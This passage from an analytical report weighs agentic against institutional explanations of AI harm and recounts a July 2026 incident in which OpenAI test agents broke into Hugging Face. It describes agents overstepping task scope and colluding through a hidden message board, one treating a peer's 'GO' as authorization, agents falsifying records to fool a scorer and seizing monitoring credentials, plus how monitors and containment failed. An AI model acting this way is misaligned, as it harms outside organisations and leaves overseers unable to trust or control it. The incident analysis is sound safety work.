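Remedies can conflict even when everyone wants to prevent the same catastrophe. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of research to stop AI systems from flattering their users. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might support this research because an AI that agrees with everything can isolate a person in false beliefs. The same person might also object to it because an AI that overrides its users' convictions gives more power to the company that trained it.

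Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, she wants central controls modelled on those for nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she proposes sector-by-sector monitoring. She would combine the two in a tiered system. This is reasonable, but a government with a limited budget would still have to decide how many inspectors to send to AI laboratories and how many to hospitals, banks and welfare offices.

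### Two counterfactual tests

A clearer way to compare the accounts is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if one thing had been different. In the operator test, which extends the earlier question about Kiro, the difference is that the AI pursued exactly what its operator wanted. In the institution test, it is that the institutions involved worked well.

An explanation is sociotechnical if better institutions would prevent the harm but a better-aligned AI would not, and agentic if the reverse is true. If either change alone would prevent the harm, then the harm required both a misaligned AI and a failing institution.

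| Case | If the AI pursued exactly what its operator wanted | If the institutions worked well | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash Crash | Some harm probably remains, because most programs already did what their owners wanted | Much less harm, with earlier and better-coordinated trading halts | Mainly sociotechnical |
| Robodebt | The harm remains, because the program made the calculation that officials had chosen | No unlawful debts, because officials would have acted on the legal advice | Sociotechnical |
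| Gradual disempowerment | The harm remains, because it does not require any AI to disobey | No harm, if "working well" includes cooperation between rival companies and countries | Sociotechnical |
| Paperclip maximizer | No harm, because its owner did not want to die for paperclips | Unclear, because people might be unable to detect the danger in time | Agentic |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Probably no break-in, because OpenAI did not want one | Probably no break-in, if OpenAI had isolated the agents properly | Both |

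Commentators disagreed about whether the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had gone "rogue". Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called it a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but recommended continuing, partly because its "peers" were doing it. This is evidence that the agents did not simply misunderstand what OpenAI wanted. It also suggests that the agents' influence on one another was part of the problem.

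The number of agents affects how to apply the operator test. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, so aligning one would probably have changed very little, while aligning all of them might have prevented it. In a process as robust as the ones Critch describes, someone who corrects one agent at a time could wrongly conclude that alignment never matters.

### What "wanted" means

The result of the operator test depends on what "wanted" means. In the Flash Crash, the mutual fund's program followed its instructions exactly, but a program also designed to get a decent price, as the fund probably wanted, might have sold more slowly and caused a smaller crash.

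Großmann warns that this flexibility can make misalignment impossible to disprove, because people can describe almost any harm afterwards as something nobody intended. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done what its users wanted. If transformers later caused a disaster, anyone judging only by results would have to call the original system misaligned.

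Großmann's proposed solution is to fix the intention in advance. Courts do something similar in negligence cases, where they judge people by what they could have known when they acted. Before Robodebt began, officials had chosen to calculate debts from averages, so by this standard the program did what its operator wanted, even if some of those officials later regretted the choice.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes an AI component with bad goals from a conflict of goals between groups of people, such as an AI company and a community its work affects. The operator test covers only the first case. Replacing "operator" with "humanity" in the test would not make it more useful, because an AI that gave all people what they wanted would by definition not disempower them.

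### What "worked well" means

The institution test has the same weakness. Perfect institutions would never build a paperclip maximizer, so by that standard every AI catastrophe is an institutional failure. But every AI catastrophe could also be called an alignment failure, since perfect alignment with humanity would have prevented it. Either side can win the argument by assuming a perfect version of its own remedy and a realistic version of the other's.

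A fairer standard is ordinary competence. A competent institution follows its own rules and acts on warnings, but it cannot detect what nobody yet knows how to detect. NASA fell short of this standard before the *Challenger* disaster, because engineers had described the danger in writing and the launch went ahead anyway. A careful laboratory that switched on a paperclip maximizer might still meet the standard, if the machine had passed every test anyone knew how to run.

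This standard leaves gradual disempowerment partly unresolved. Each government and company could be competent and still be unable to persuade its rivals to slow down. Preventing the harm would require new institutions that could enforce an agreement between these rivals, and nobody knows whether people could create such institutions in time.

### Harms that survive one test or both

Some harms have a backup cause that would have produced them anyway. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records to finish its task sooner, but a careless update by the hospital's staff would have deleted them an hour later. Correcting only the agent or only the staff's update would not have saved the records, so an investigator who tested each change separately would conclude that neither mattered. The solution is to ask what would have happened if both had gone right.

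Perrow's purest system accidents, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong, are a harder case. The harm would occur even if the AI were aligned and the institutions competent. The explanation is sociotechnical but doesn't involve institutional failure.

Critch tells a similar story about a "flash war". Two countries each build a system to detect an attack and promise to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In one version the weapons respond automatically, and in another people follow standing orders to retaliate. Better detectors would reduce the risk, but Critch points out that the policy of answering threats with threats is also an essential part of the cause.

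The institution test gives no clear answer here. The armed forces carried out their orders competently, so in that sense the institutions worked. Someone could reply that two countries that can destroy each other because of one faulty signal lack working institutions between them. This disagreement is about what counts as an institution, so more facts about the war would not settle it.

### The part of the dichotomy that survives

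An AI disaster can have both agentic and sociotechnical causes. The Hugging Face incident, for example, apparently needed both a misaligned agent and a failure of containment. The distinction is still more than a matter of description. If the relevant assumptions about capability hold, gradual disempowerment could happen even with every AI system serving its operator, and a sufficiently deceptive agent could defeat even a competent institution.

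The dichotomy therefore holds only for particular pathways, and only after someone has specified what the operator wants and how well an institution has to work. It gives no general reason to prefer either alignment research or institutional reform. That choice depends on how likely each pathway is and how much each remedy would reduce its risk, and the camps still disagree about both.

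## How weakened institutions let misaligned agents do harm

A hybrid pathway is a route to catastrophe that requires both institutional failure and a misaligned AI agent. If an agent has bad objectives but little access, and its supervisors notice what it does, its developer can usually fix the problem. A careless company whose AI does only what people want will have accidents, but no agent will exploit them.

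By the counterfactual tests, correcting either failure in a hybrid pathway would prevent the harm. The pathway may still be hard to block, because both failures can have the same cause. For example, a company in a hurry may train and monitor its agents poorly.

### How institutions help agents, and how agents weaken institutions

A weakening institution can give an agent authority it should not have. Suppose a company lets an agent approve small payments and raises the limit every few months because nothing has gone wrong. After three years the agent can empty the company's accounts, although nobody decided to give it that much authority.

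Erosion can also remove a check on authority the agent already has. If reviewers spend about a second on each case, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, the agent's formal powers stay the same but hardly anyone can stop it.

The institution may also keep warnings from the people who could act on them. For example, the person who could switch the agent off may not hear about a problem that someone else in the company knows about. This kind of erosion is the hardest to see from outside, because the permissions and the reviewers may all be in order.

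Agents can weaken institutions in turn. Suppose an agent mishandles 2 percent of its tasks but hides three quarters of its errors, so managers see an error rate of 0.5 percent. If the company halves its checks whenever the known rate is below 1 percent, the remaining errors become even harder to find. This can happen without the agent planning to escape supervision, as long as it has learned that hidden mistakes are penalized less than visible ones.

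### Christiano's early version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) is an influential early account of such a pathway. In the slower of its two parts, machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but less so at achieving what they care about, such as fewer crimes. Institutions increasingly pursue the measurable substitutes, and people gradually lose the ability to correct them.

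In the sudden part, training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so brings them more influence, so tests do not expose them. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to misbehave. This puts other systems in conditions they were not trained for, and they fail too.

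Christiano expected the two parts to interact. In this hybrid pathway, the slow part removes the people and institutions that could have caught the influence-seeking systems early.

The essay describes a possible future without offering data, and the sudden part of its story is open to Thorstad's objection that a system may not pursue influence at any cost even if influence is useful to it. But the story has aged well in that it requires only many capable systems that respond badly to the same shock, not a single superintelligent machine.

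### Why safeguards fail together

A made-up example shows how much a shared shock can matter. Suppose a laboratory has four safeguards against a dangerous agent: limited permissions, an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and a shutdown procedure. The laboratory is under pressure 10 percent of the time, perhaps before a major release. Each safeguard fails 50 percent of the time under pressure and 10 percent of the time in normal periods. Within either kind of period, the failures are independent.

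The average failure rate of each safeguard is

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 14%.

An auditor who knew only this average, and treated the safeguards as independent, would calculate the chance that all four fail as

0.14⁴ ≈ 0.038%.

The true chance is

0.9 × 0.10⁴ + 0.1 × 0.50⁴ ≈ 0.63%,

which is about 16 times higher. Nearly 99 percent of these joint failures happen under pressure.

The auditor would also misjudge the remedies. A fifth safeguard of the same kind would only halve the risk, though the auditor would expect it to cut the risk to a seventh. Making the original four more robust, so that each fails 30 percent of the time under pressure instead of 50, would reduce the risk much more, to about 0.09 percent.

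These figures apply to trouble that arrives at random, such as a circuit fault. A misaligned agent might be able to tell when the laboratory was under pressure and act only then. In that case, all four safeguards would fail 6.25 percent of the time, ten times as often as for random trouble. This is the main reason to think that a hybrid pathway could be more dangerous than separate studies of its two parts suggest.

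### What OpenAI assumed before the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented hybrid case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking the test broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems to find information that would help them pass. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

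According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do. That is a sensible way to run such a test, provided that the test environment contains the models. OpenAI relied on isolating each agent from the internet and from the other agents, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet.

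OpenAI says it tested the environment and chose these controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents found flaws in the shared service that nobody had known about, so a competent laboratory might still have failed to build a secure environment at the first attempt.

OpenAI may have relied too heavily on isolation when it was running tens of thousands of agents. If, for example, each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 70 percent. Once the agents could exchange messages, all of them could use what one had discovered.

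ExploitGym's creators acknowledge that some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and agents stuck on such tasks were the most likely to look for other ways to pass. These tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

### Who saw the warnings

Agents first left messages for one another in May. OpenAI had several chances to find out what was happening before anyone outside the company suffered harm.

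| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
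| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

By 5 July, one group at OpenAI had known about the message board for more than a month and another for a week. Yet according to OpenAI, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident. They treated the outage as a security flaw to repair. The repair wiped the message board, but the agents had built a new one by 8 July.

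This closely resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy. OpenAI does not indicate that anyone concealed anything, and each group seems to have handled the part of the problem that reached it.

The evidence that the whole episode was normalization of deviance is weaker. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in all current leading models, so staff may have seen the June alert as another example of a familiar problem. That would resemble NASA's attitude to damaged O-rings. But OpenAI missed signals for only a few weeks, while NASA relaxed its limits over years, and OpenAI has not published its reasoning for the June decision.

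OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while investigating the break-in. It had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI knew it was involved.

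OpenAI published two accounts of the warnings on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings contributed to the incident. "Should have" is more accurate, because staff had identified the message board two weeks before the break-in.

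### What the agents did to the evidence

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most agents wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never installed this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

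The mistaken belief still affected oversight, because it led agents to look for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries. All the examples it found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. But investigators read the same kind of record, so an agent that learns to fool a scorer may also fool them.

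On 19 July the agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, along with hundreds of other secrets. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to disable the tool. About two and a half hours before they obtained them, the tool had raised the alert that led to the agents' discovery. A company that relied on the same tool but was slower to check its alerts might have lost its main source of warnings.

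The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. METR says the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Investigators lose some independence when they can study agents only with the help of similar agents.

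### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It had such monitors before July, but they did not cover these tests. It is also writing rules about who must be told of a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

The most important change is to the burden of proof, because staff are now expected to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A lack of clear data now stops the work, which is the opposite of what happened on the night before the *Challenger* launch. The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the alert had counted as serious enough.

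OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. But during its investigation the company used hindsight to make the monitors better at detecting exactly this kind of behaviour, so success on this incident is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

The technical report calls for several independent controls, which is the right response to common-cause failure. But many of the controls OpenAI is adding depend on its own models to read the agents' reasoning, review risky actions and search for security flaws. If these models miss the same problems, or are as sympathetic to other agents as METR's assistant seemed to be, the controls will tend to fail together. Rules that limit network access do not have that weakness, and OpenAI has tightened those as well.

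Outsiders cannot yet check most of this. METR agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential information. METR says no removal affected its conclusions except where noted. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions. Barkett and colleagues recommend a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Legal demands may also produce more evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

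### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, attacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into three organizations. The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attacks. Meta has reported a similar problem, according to Axios.

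Anthropic said it had misconfigured the tests, which may make its case less of a hybrid than OpenAI's. A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack the systems it encounters. If a wrong setting connected the model to a real company, and it took that company for part of the exercise, it did what its operator had asked and the fault lay with the people who set up the test. If it realized the target was real and carried on, its conduct was also misaligned. At Hugging Face, the agents' own reasoning is good evidence that they realized their target was real.

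The similarity between the companies counts against the idea that OpenAI was uniquely careless. It does not show whether agents or organizations are the bigger problem, because the companies train their models in similar ways and face similar commercial pressure.

Months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's tests and the public announcement, and the order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted other companies to search their records. If so, some incidents come to light only because another company disclosed one. The Decoder reports that shortly before Anthropic's announcement, METR had urged companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

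### Which was the cause and which the occasion

One reading of the Hugging Face incident is that the agents' conduct caused it and OpenAI's weaknesses only gave them the opportunity. Many companies have flawed software and poor communication between departments, but their programs do not break into other firms as a result.

The agents' reasoning supports this reading. METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack joined in. Others recognized the activity as hacking and refused, so the environment did not make participation automatic. OpenAI described one agent that held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization, although no manager at OpenAI had given permission.

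The opposite reading is that OpenAI's organization caused the breach and its agents only triggered it. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, leans toward this reading. OpenAI gave extremely persistent agents tasks that may have been impossible, let them work for days, and left its best monitors off. It had known for a decade that models cheat when cheating is rewarded, so an investigator would naturally ask why nobody had prepared for it.

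The timing favours the organizational reading. The message board was first seen about six weeks before the break-in, and the laboratory's own staff had traced the June alert two weeks before the break-in. A competent laboratory might well have missed the unknown flaws, but it could probably have prevented the harm by acting on either warning.

But this reading becomes less convincing as agents improve. The agents at Hugging Face crashed a service, set off alarms and wrote openly about what they were doing. Quieter agents might have given the organization no warnings to miss, in which case its competence would have mattered much less.

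The agents' dispositions and the company's failures were also connected, though the two readings treat them as separate. OpenAI found that during training the experimental model had sometimes received rewards for getting around restrictions, and that it did so more often as training went on. Part of that training took place in May and June, while the first message board was running. So when OpenAI failed to follow up the warning in May, it left a weakness in place and probably also let the model learn to use it. OpenAI says, with reasonable caution, only that this training "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. If it did, the institutional failure helped produce the misaligned agent, and asking which of the two was the real cause is not very useful.

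### What contained incidents say about existential risk

One objection is that all these incidents were contained and fell far short of an existential catastrophe. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected, and nobody died.

The objection is mostly right. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, evidence for one step towards an existential catastrophe is not evidence for the next. The break-in is strong evidence that agents can get past one company's barriers and harm another, but it provides very little evidence that they could spread across society or prevent people from recovering.

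A contained event can still justify a large proportional change in a small estimate. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that agents would ever break out and attack a third party, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that this would eventually lead to an existential catastrophe if it happened. Their overall estimate would be 1 in 50,000. Now that a break-out has happened, it rises to 1 in 10,000, which is five times as high but still low. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about the steps from a break-out to a catastrophe.

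Why the damage stopped matters more than the fact that it did, and some of the reasons are reassuring. The victim had its own defences and did not have to wait for OpenAI. The agents were also pursuing a trivial goal, and most of them had no reason to continue once their test was over.

Other reasons look more like luck. Many of the agents leading the attack stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, before Hugging Face shut them out, and METR could not find out why. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems six days after losing access to Hugging Face. Even after OpenAI had understood the problem and wanted to stop every copy of the experimental model and closely related models, it found one still running on 29 July.

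Switching the model off caused OpenAI little disruption beyond delaying some projects, because only a small number of its staff used it, for research. If hospitals and banks had relied on the same model, OpenAI would have had 30 minutes to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the certain harm of turning it off.
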